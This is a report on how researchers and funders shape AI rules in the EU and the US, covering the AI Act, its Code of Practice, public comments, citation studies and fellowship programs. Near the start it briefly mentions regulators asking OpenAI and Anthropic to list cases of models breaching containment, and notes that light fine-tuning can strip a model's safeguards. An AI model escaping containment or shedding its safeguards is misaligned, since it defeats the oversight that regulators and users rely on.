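The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the AI Office. Its members can send one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if they think a model belongs in the systemic-risk category even though it is below the compute threshold. The Commission can then investigate the model, test it or designate it as having systemic risk, but it does not have to. The panel cannot give a company orders.

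The panel's clearest contribution so far is its help with the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* acknowledges the panel's help, and this is grade 2 evidence because the Commission is the regulator. The experts had been in their posts for only about five months, and the companies were legally required to answer.

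Commissioned research has had a less certain effect. The Joint Research Centre's pool of outside experts worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of its six studies was the paper that recommended a higher compute threshold. In another, the experts proposed that when a company modifies someone else's model, the result should count as a new model if its behavior has changed enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission instead based the test on whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Companies can apply this test more easily, but it can miss modifications that remove a model's safeguards, because a small amount of further training can be enough to do that.

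### Who can afford to write a standard?

The duties for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act depend on technical standards, which two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write in a joint committee. Companies do not have to follow an approved standard, but if they do, authorities and courts presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following the Code of Practice does not create this presumption.

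Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide updated in 2025, describe six steps:

1. The Commission requests a standard and sets a delivery date.
2. Technical experts draft it in a working group, by consensus.
3. National standards bodies send comments, which often conflict.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised draft.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

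Drafting a standard involves policy choices. For example, a standard could specify who must judge a system's remaining risks "acceptable" under Article 9 and whether the provider must consult the people affected. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, but Pouget and colleagues doubt that the AI committee can set similar numerical limits for such a varied technology.

The committee does not pay its experts or cover their travel, and national bodies usually charge a fee to join. A large company can assign an employee to this work for years, while an academic has to find a grant or do it in spare time. The EU provides some funding for consumer groups, trade unions and small firms, but many respondents to a Commission consultation thought it far too little. Critics say well-resourced technology companies dominate the process as a result. Confidentiality rules also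 forbid participants to disclose working drafts, and a working group can settle an argument by leaving the disputed material out.

The committee first met in June 2021 and missed its deadline of April 30, 2025. A few weeks later, the press reported that most of the standards would arrive only after the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026, so companies would have had to follow the rules without them. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups that autumn and found that both wanted guidance sooner.

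### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk rules. Talks between Parliament and the member states broke down in spring 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the main dispute was whether machinery and medical devices should follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act.

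The legislators later reached a deal. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The duties that grew out of the 2019 ethics guidelines will therefore take effect more than eight years after the expert group published the guidelines, while the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added much later, are already in force.

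Civil society groups had little say in the delay. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum to represent them and other interested parties, but it did not yet exist while legislators were negotiating. That spring, 35 organizations and researchers complained that the main discussions of the proposal had involved a small group, mostly from industry. The Forum held its second meeting in November 2026.

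### More influence per hour?

For the thirteen experts who wrote the Code, an hour of drafting probably achieved far more than an hour of lobbying for an amendment. They finished it in about ten months, and most leading developers agreed to follow it. Their names are on its chapters, so readers do not have to infer their role from matching phrases. The nearly one thousand other participants had much weaker access, and the confidentiality agreement makes it hard to show that any one comment changed a clause. Working on technical standards is less worthwhile for most academics because it takes years and they have to fund it themselves.

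The main objection to the Code is this same concentration of influence. Nobody elected the chairs, no formal vote took place, and some experts think the Code goes beyond what the Act says, most obviously on external evaluation. A safety researcher may like this outcome, but different chairs could have used the same freedom to leave out loss of control.

The chairs consulted members of Parliament during every round, and Parliament's lead negotiators accepted the final version as a compromise that kept "core protections". The AI Board also approved it. The AI Office had considerable control, since it chose the chairs and advised them on the law. The Office itself wrote the template for summaries of training data, although the Act had listed that subject for the Code. Every developer must use the template, whether or not it signed the Code.

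Torchio and Goodger mention accusations of regulatory capture. Industry had better access than other participants, and some of the late cuts suited it. But the final Code kept external evaluation and public summaries of risk assessments, so the case for capture is incomplete. Companies' strongest advantage was that they could refuse to sign. They will have the same advantage when the AI Office reviews the Code, which is due by 2027.

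## Do consultations, public comments and cited research change the rules?

Written comments sometimes change a rule, but the best recent studies, most of which cover subjects other than AI, find effects that are modest or hard to separate from other causes. Research on AI comments in the United States has measured what people send to officials, but not what officials do with it. Counting citations in government documents is a poor way to measure influence, because officials cite comments they reject and also use research without citing it.

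### What commenters tell US agencies about AI

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. Some dockets concerned proposed rules, and others were requests for information, in which an agency asks for views before deciding whether to act. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after dropping copies from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations, then linked each citation to the organization that supplied it.

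A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten sources and about eight times as many research articles.

| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
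| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the groups that represent them.

More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions, so self-citation was not limited to industry.

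The researchers tested for "information capture", a form of regulatory capture in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than officials can handle. They found little sign of it in the comments alone. This result is useful, but counting citations is an imperfect test because a developer's most valuable information may be unpublished data about its own models, which a citation count would miss. Tran and colleagues also point out that AI companies have far better access than other groups to the media, lobbying and congressional hearings.

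The study measures the evidence commenters cited, not whether it changed the rules. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so the researchers could not compare the comments with a set of final rules. They also did not examine how commenters used each source, and a comment can cite a paper to attack it.

### The rise of preprints

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the research articles cited in the AI comments. The researchers found no significant difference in how much each type of commenter relied on preprints after accounting for differences among individual organizations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. That share will probably rise because some of the others were still recent.

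In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched a database of scholarly publications for papers on AI and policy. They found that citations to preprints also grew in these papers between 2015 and 2024, in the United States, Europe and South Korea. Growth was steady in South Korea, but the United States saw sharp increases that the researchers link to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Because the study looked at scholarly papers, it does not show that officials read more preprints.

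Preprints are attractive because peer review can take six months to two years, by which time a comment period has closed and the models under discussion may be out of date. But they also give officials more claims that no independent reviewer has checked, and Suh and colleagues warn that policymakers may not be able to tell these from reviewed claims. In the AI comments, 64.1 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

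### Do comments change US rules?

Alexander Love (*Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, 2026) examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. He tracked changes to the binding text separately from the preamble, the explanation an agency publishes with a rule. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response.

Love argues that agencies cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court. Levin (2025) writes in the Yale Law Journal Forum that the Supreme Court now treats considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency can meet this duty by explaining why it disagrees. This would also explain Love's finding that agencies often cite comments they reject from well-resourced groups, which can afford to sue.

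The remaining third is not a success rate for comments, because agencies do not cite every comment they receive and may have had other reasons for making a change that a commenter wanted.

The political scientist Susan Yackee has done much of the research on who benefits from public comments. In *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), she criticized earlier researchers for often treating interest groups as if they could influence agencies only indirectly, for example through Congress. In another paper that year, she and Jason Yackee found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Studies from around 2000 had found little evidence of a business advantage, so the question is not completely settled.

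Businesses may also have an advantage after the comment period. The White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can lobby it during the review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules reviewed this way. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

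Businesses' comments on AI cite less research than those of any other kind of organization, so if businesses have more influence on AI rules too, it is not because they cite more research. Officials may care more about what a rule would cost a company, or about the risk of a lawsuit. But nobody has tested this in AI, and Yackee's studies concern other subjects and are at least a decade old.

### Rules change even when nobody comments

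A more detailed study shows why influence is hard to measure. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They split the rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions, rather than asking whether a whole rule had changed, and matched comments to the obligations they addressed.

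Commenters addressed 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6 percent. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the rest. But this gap could exist because some rulemakings attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were still about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

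Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3 percent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. Some obligations had both and count in each group. Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. The agency may have made those revisions because of White House review, statutory deadlines or the threat of litigation, or because it changed its mind.

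These figures have weaknesses. More than half of all EPA comments arrive only as attachments, and Fan and Yao recovered a small sample of them, so they probably missed many detailed comments from organizations. Their "revised" category also includes small edits that don't change a company's duties. When they checked by hand, they found that software that compared wording was bad at telling these edits from substantive changes.

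Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* also finds that proposals change a great deal. It reports a higher rate of change than the EPA study, in which nearly half of the proposed obligations survived unchanged. Part of the difference may come from Leahey's method, which can mistake a reworded obligation for a lost one.

A researcher who objects to a clause that later changes has little basis for claiming credit, because the clause had roughly an even chance of changing anyway.

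Whether agencies change a rule also depends on what commenters ask for. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to challenges to a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response.

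### Think tanks as intermediaries

Most academics do not write comments on proposed rules, and their work usually reaches officials through someone else's report. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, studied this process using about two million policy documents published from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations, including federal agencies, states and cities.

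One study examined 81,163 citations from government documents to other policy documents. Cited documents with no scientific references usually came from another government body, while those that cited at least one scientific publication came most often from think tanks. The pattern held across policy areas and was especially strong in Congress. One scientific reference is a low bar for calling a document "science-based", but the contrast suggests that officials rely on think tanks to find and interpret research.

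Congressional committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control. Think tanks with a political leaning also cited think tanks on their own side about five times as often as those on the other side. This separation has grown since 1998, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cite one another.

Documents that used science were less partisan. They were more likely to cite organizations the study classed as non-ideological, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Kim and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Science may reduce partisanship, or researchers may publish more on subjects that were already less partisan.

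The data end in September 2021, before Congress and the states had done most of their work on AI. If the pattern still holds, an AI researcher who works only with think tanks on one political side can expect less attention from committees after the other party wins. Even a non-ideological label may not help much. RAND has one, and Senator Cruz still attacked its part in Biden's executive order.

### Why a citation is weak evidence of use

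Few government documents cite research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analyzed 17.5 million documents in Overton, a commercial database of policy documents from around the world. They found that 4.7 percent of government documents cited scholarly work, compared with 31.0 percent of think tank documents and 20.9 percent of those from intergovernmental organizations. Documents on law and politics were among the least likely to cite research.

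Officials may have consulted research in the other 95 percent without naming it in the final text, as Murat and colleagues suggest. The database also misses some references, particularly those in Japanese or Chinese and those to papers without a standard digital identifier. But missed references cannot fully explain the low figure, since the figure for all documents from the United States is only 5.0 percent.

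The share of research papers cited in policy documents is just as low. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 18 million papers published from 2010 to 2019. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them. The share was 12.34 percent in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93 percent in mathematics and computer science, the field that includes most technical work on AI.

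Citations also take years to accumulate. Policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of the papers from 2010 and 0.78 percent of those from 2019. A legislature can therefore pass an AI law before the papers behind it appear in a count like this. Review articles were cited more often than other papers, at over 8 percent, perhaps because an official can learn about a whole field from one document.

A citation count can overstate or understate experts' influence on a rule. It includes sources that officials added to support a decision they had already made, and it leaves out advice they received in person. For example, it would miss RAND's advice on Biden's order, because the order does not name RAND.

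For the same reason, an agency's citation of a comment should count as grade 2 evidence (an official drafter credits the source) only if the agency says it changed the text because of the comment. Otherwise, the citation shows only that someone at the agency read the comment, or at least had to answer it.

### What happens to comments in the EU

The European Commission has no legal duty to respond to comments, so it has less reason than a US agency to cite the comments it rejects. It publishes full drafts of many of its delegated and implementing acts and takes comments on them for four weeks, so researchers can compare each draft with the final version.

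*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024), still a preliminary draft, examined 482 regulations and 129,153 comments to see whether comments changed the rules. A comment counted as successful if the Commission changed the binding text as the commenter had asked. Logeart used plagiarism-detection methods to identify these cases, then checked the results with GPT-4.

Among similar comments, those from organizations that had met senior Commission officials were 25 percent more likely to succeed. This is a relative difference, so if four in 100 comments succeeded without such meetings, five in 100 would succeed with them. The advantage came mainly from meetings with the Commission's presidency or with directors-general, the officials who run its departments.

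Logeart compared comments of similar quality from similar kinds of organizations, and used the 2019 change of Commission to study why access to officials might matter. The results suggest that current political connections matter more than the information an organization supplies or its knowledge of how the Commission works. However, officials may prefer to meet organizations they already agree with, which would make access look more influential than it is.

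None of these 482 regulations is directly about AI, but the Commission would use the same procedure, a delegated act, to raise the AI Act's compute threshold. Access to the people who negotiated the Act was also uneven. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* found that 66 percent of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. The organization campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its count of meetings does not show what anyone gained from them.

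Two studies use the 2020 consultation on the Commission's White Paper on AI. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analyzed 505 responses from organizations and individuals based in the EU or with an office there. They examined what kind of regulation each group preferred, but did not test whether anyone got it.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared the consultation responses with the final Act. Ideas that respondents had expressed as workable duties, such as oversight procedures or administrative responsibilities, were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to the demands of legal drafting, since general aspirations are hard to enforce. The treatment of the expert group's ethics guidelines fits this account, because human oversight became an article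 and societal wellbeing went into a recital. But the thesis measures how closely the Act resembles the responses, which doesn't show that they influenced it. The Commission already wanted a law with enforceable duties, so it might have written similar ones without the consultation.

### What can a researcher expect from a comment?

Consultations, public comments and cited research most likely produce no visible change in the rules. US agencies have a duty to respond to comments on proposed rules, but not to responses to requests for information, which make up part of the AI record. Agencies can also avoid taking comments. In *Access Denied*, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term, and found that the agencies had skipped the comment period for 182 of them. US law does allow exceptions to the comment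 requirement, and both researchers work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes many of the administration's policies.

A narrow comment on one clause probably has a better chance of changing a rule than a general argument for stricter regulation. Few other people are likely to have written about that clause, and agencies accept clarifications more readily than changes of policy. A clarification can matter a lot in AI. For example, whether a rule counts the computation used in fine-tuning may decide which models it covers.

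Evidence in a comment seems to help, although a long list of references may not. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But what regulators remember finding useful may differ from what influenced their decisions.

Diverse allies probably help too. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A safety institute that signs with a consumer group and a software company might therefore do better than three safety institutes together. Sending thousands of identical letters has little measurable effect.

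In Brussels, researchers who have never met the responsible officials start at a disadvantage, and writing a better comment may not overcome it. Even a correct and early warning can fail. In 2021, researchers warned the Commission about general-purpose AI, but the Council's next draft exempted it. Their submission still left a dated public record of their proposal, which a private conversation with an official would not have done.

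## What do staff moves, fellowships and funders contribute?

Researchers who take government jobs can influence drafts that outsiders never see. Their influence is hard to prove because the drafts are secret and official biographies list people's posts but rarely the clauses they wrote. Private donors pay for some of these moves. The best-known donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics accuse it of filling Washington with people who share its view of AI risk.

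### What a person adds to a paper

If a paper proposes that AI developers report their largest training runs, someone still has to tell the White House which statute would let a president demand the reports. In April 2023 Jason Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested the Defense Production Act to a Senate subcommittee. President Biden's order relied on that law six months later. Matheny had worked at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy before becoming RAND's president, so he probably had a good idea of which powers were available. The shared choice of statute is grade 3 evidence of influence. The details differed. Matheny's advice was for the Defense Department, and his example of a large cluster was 1,000 chips, far fewer than the order's threshold implied.

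People in government can also act at short notice. After COVID-19 struck, the nonprofit TechCongress sent 22 technologists to work in Congress. TechCongress's founder said in a piece for the think tank New America that they wrote the technology provisions of the relief packages. This is a participant's claim, so it is grade 4, but it is plausible because Congress passed those bills in a hurry and had few technologists on its staff.

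Congress still has few AI specialists. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first. He said that in other offices the person responsible for AI also handles several other subjects. A visiting researcher in such an office may be the only person who can tell whether an amendment makes technical sense.

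### Holding a post and changing a text

| Person | Earlier work | Public role | Closest text | Evidence of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University | White House technology posts, 2021–22 | Executive Order 14110, written after he left | Grade 3: he had proposed the same legal basis |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and CSET researcher | White House posts, 2021–25, including special adviser on AI | Executive Order 14110 | Nothing public on a particular clause |
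| Elizabeth Kelly | Lawyer and economic policy official | White House adviser, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Domestic parts of Executive Order 14110 | Grade 2: the Commerce Department credited her |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher; founded the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the US institute from 2024 | No binding rule | None |
| Jade Leung | Governance researcher, including at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK institute; prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 | No binding rule | None |
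| Marietje Schaake | Member of the European Parliament, then Stanford | Chair of a Code of Practice working group, 2024–25 | The Code's Safety and Security chapter | The chapter names her as a chair |
| Dean Ball | Mercatus Center researcher | White House adviser for a few months in 2025 | AI Action Plan | Grade 4: his own account |

Kelly, a lawyer and not an AI researcher, has the best-documented role in a US order of anyone in this table. Christiano and Leung are much better known among safety researchers, but the institutes they joined tested models with companies' cooperation and could not stop a release. The two may have influenced how governments evaluate models, which could affect later rules, but no legal text shows this yet.

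Schaake moved in the opposite direction, from making law to studying it. Without becoming an official again, she then helped write a document that many AI developers have agreed to follow.

Presence at a signing can also be misleading evidence of who drafted an order. A photograph in Desouza (2026), *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, shows President Trump handing a pen to Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former venture capitalist, after signing an order in December 2025. Krishnan was clearly close to the decision, but the photograph does not show whether he wrote any of the order.

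### How the placement schemes work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of hiring difficulties at CSET in 2019. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit staff there, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. Open Philanthropy set up a trial fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

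Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes how Horizon selects and places fellows for 2027. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit for interviews and complete a short paid test. Selected applicants train part-time from January to March, then approach offices they would like to work in. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all fellows find a host. Horizon pays most fellows $130,000 a year, junior fellows $78,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, but the host organization directs their work. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

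A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Horizon now has more than 100 current and former fellows, and says over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

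The Horizon Institute for Public Service is also trying to place people faster. Its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced a fellowship that sends experienced specialists to federal offices as soon as possible. The ordinary fellowship takes about a year from application to start, and an executive order may already be finished by then.

TechCongress is older and works only with Congress. According to TechCongress' *About Us*, it has placed 130 fellows since 2016. Early-career fellows serve for ten months, and those later in their careers serve for twelve. They attend a three-week orientation before interviewing with offices. A job description carried by America's Future (2026) listed writing legislation and preparing hearings among their duties. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 class. Nine have AI among their subjects, often alongside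 energy, privacy or defense. Only two of the descriptions mention AI governance or regulation.

Relatively few fellows stay in Congress. Of the first 123 people TechCongress placed, 30 had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. TechCongress says more than two-thirds remain somewhere in the public sector.

Both schemes have trouble showing what their fellows changed. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to pass a law on open government data and to draft a House report on technology monopolies, but it doesn't identify the passages they wrote. Its clearest influence on a statute was a provision for another fellowship. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), TechCongress's founder said that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen had put a fellowship "modeled on TechCongress" into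 the 2020 defense bill. Anyone can compare the two fellowships, so this is grade 3 evidence.

The best-known question about a Horizon fellow is whether one helped shape the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks introduced it after hosting a fellow, and other senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked about the fellow's role, so the evidence is grade 4. Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, since he had already been writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, though the same fellow was in his office when he wrote them.

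### Recruiting for the safety institutes

Britain recruited senior researchers into government early. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. It hired Yarin Gal from Oxford, Leung from OpenAI and later Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. They could test models and advise ministers, but no British law gives their findings legal force.

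The US institute started later, and a new president took office soon afterwards. The institute continued under the name CAISI, but Kelly left in February 2025, just as the government began dismissing large numbers of staff.

Recent recruits across the government were especially easy to dismiss. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains that about a quarter of federal AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation. Rules and offices lasted better than staff. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists procurement reforms and public inventories of AI uses among the Biden-era measures that Trump's budget office kept.

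By December 2025 CAISI was recruiting again. ExecutiveGov reported that it had 17 tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan and planned to use ordinary federal hiring, guest researchers and partnerships with nonprofits. Guest researchers and nonprofit partners can contribute without becoming civil servants. This helps an agency short of specialists, but it raises the question of who pays these outside contributors. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends that Congress authorize the center in law and protect its work from political turnover. The current administration has already renamed the center, and without such protection the next one could easily dismantle it.

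### The criticism of Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarized in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

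Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows worked on policies in which their funder had a stake.

The funding is concentrated. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 39 percent came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are Open Philanthropy's main funders. Another 46 percent came through two organizations that pass on other donors' money, so the filings don't show who gave it. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon has given $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which runs its own AI policy fellowship, and $240,000 to TechCongress.

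The same people and donors also work in or fund several organizations that officials might consult separately. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of CSET, which Matheny founded and where Buchanan and Zwetsloot worked. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, according to Senator Ted Cruz's letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. RAND hosted Horizon fellows, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board. A Senate aide who asked CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow for advice might have taken their answers for three independent opinions, although Open Philanthropy had funded all three sources.

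Some of the people and funders involved also had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Zwetsloot briefly worked there as a contractor. According to Cruz's letter, Tasha McCauley held a position at RAND and sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

Many of the people in this network have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes catastrophic risks. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) similarly charged that Anthropic's allies were backing organizations that warn about AI. These critics want fewer restrictions on AI, whereas many of the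 critics of 2023 wanted stricter rules for companies. Both groups complain that funders present one view of AI as neutral expertise.

### How well do the replies answer it?

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices direct fellows' work. It refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation. Horizon also ran a three-day workshop in August 2026 with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank where Ball now works, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) and The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025).

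These are good answers to the charge of partisanship, but they only partly answer the charge that the scheme favors one school of thought, because someone who worries mainly about AI catastrophes can work for either party. A funder can also influence policy by choosing which subjects to support, without telling anyone what to conclude. Most of Horizon's early fellows specialized in AI or biotechnology, and Open Philanthropy listed AI and biosecurity among its programs on global catastrophic risks. A scheme designed by a labor or civil rights foundation would probably have recruited different experts.

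Disclosure rules help with some conflicts. Open Philanthropy has a policy for disclosing and resolving conflicts of interest among staff who investigate and recommend grants. That policy doesn't address Stretton's objection, which was to what fellows do after they arrive in an office. TechCongress goes further by refusing corporate money and limiting each funder to 25 percent of its budget. Good Ventures' share of the grants to Horizon over the three years as a whole would have exceeded that limit.

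Defenders also point to industry's larger resources. Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than twice what the tax filings show Horizon receiving over three years. The comparison shows the relative size of the sums but not the difference in access, because a fellow joins the Senate staff that a lobbyist has to persuade from outside.

The best argument for the fellowships is that government lacks expertise and someone has to supply it. Without the fellows, many offices would probably rely more on companies for technical advice. The obvious remedy is for Congress to pay for its own experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild the technical advisory staff it lost in 1995 under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Zwetsloot largely agrees, and told the Chronicle that fellowships are too small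 to be a long-term solution and that government needs this capacity permanently.

Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's money led to a particular clause in a binding AI rule. The question remains open because the influence critics describe would mostly affect which problems officials notice, which would leave little trace in a legal text.

### From government to AI companies

Officials also leave for the industry they helped oversee. Kelly joined Anthropic after running the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed an agreement to test the company's models. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic.

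Moves from government to companies are not typical. Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the AI industry. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 people who had led federal agencies' work on AI and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did move to a company and now has the same title at GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

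Officials who hope for a job at an AI company might go easier on it, and former officials can tell their new employers how a regulator thinks. But working at a company can also make people more skeptical of it, and Zwetsloot says some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. Counting how many people move between government and AI companies cannot separate these effects.

Cédric O, a former French minister and Mistral shareholder who criticized the EU's planned rules for foundation models, is still the clearest example of a former official taking a company's side on AI legislation. No official has credited him with France's opposition to those rules.

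## Why are safety proposals weakened or rejected?

Safety proposals are usually weakened or rejected for four reasons: they would cost companies money, experts disagree about the danger, politicians fear helping rivals abroad, or the wording is too vague to enforce. Most failed proposals met several of these at once, and the reason an official gives in public may not be the deciding one. Companies can strengthen any of these objections by lobbying, funding research and spending on elections, and some also draft legislation.

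### The AI Liability Directive and the cost to firms

A person who sues over harm from an AI system may be unable to prove who was at fault, because the evidence is in a company's software and records. In November 2019 a European Commission expert group on liability, separate from the one that wrote the ethics guidelines, proposed strict liability for operators of risky technology in public places, such as self-driving vehicles. Operators would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The group also proposed that if a company had failed to keep required logs, courts would assume that the missing records supported the victim. In October 2020 the European Parliament also called for strict liability for high-risk AI.

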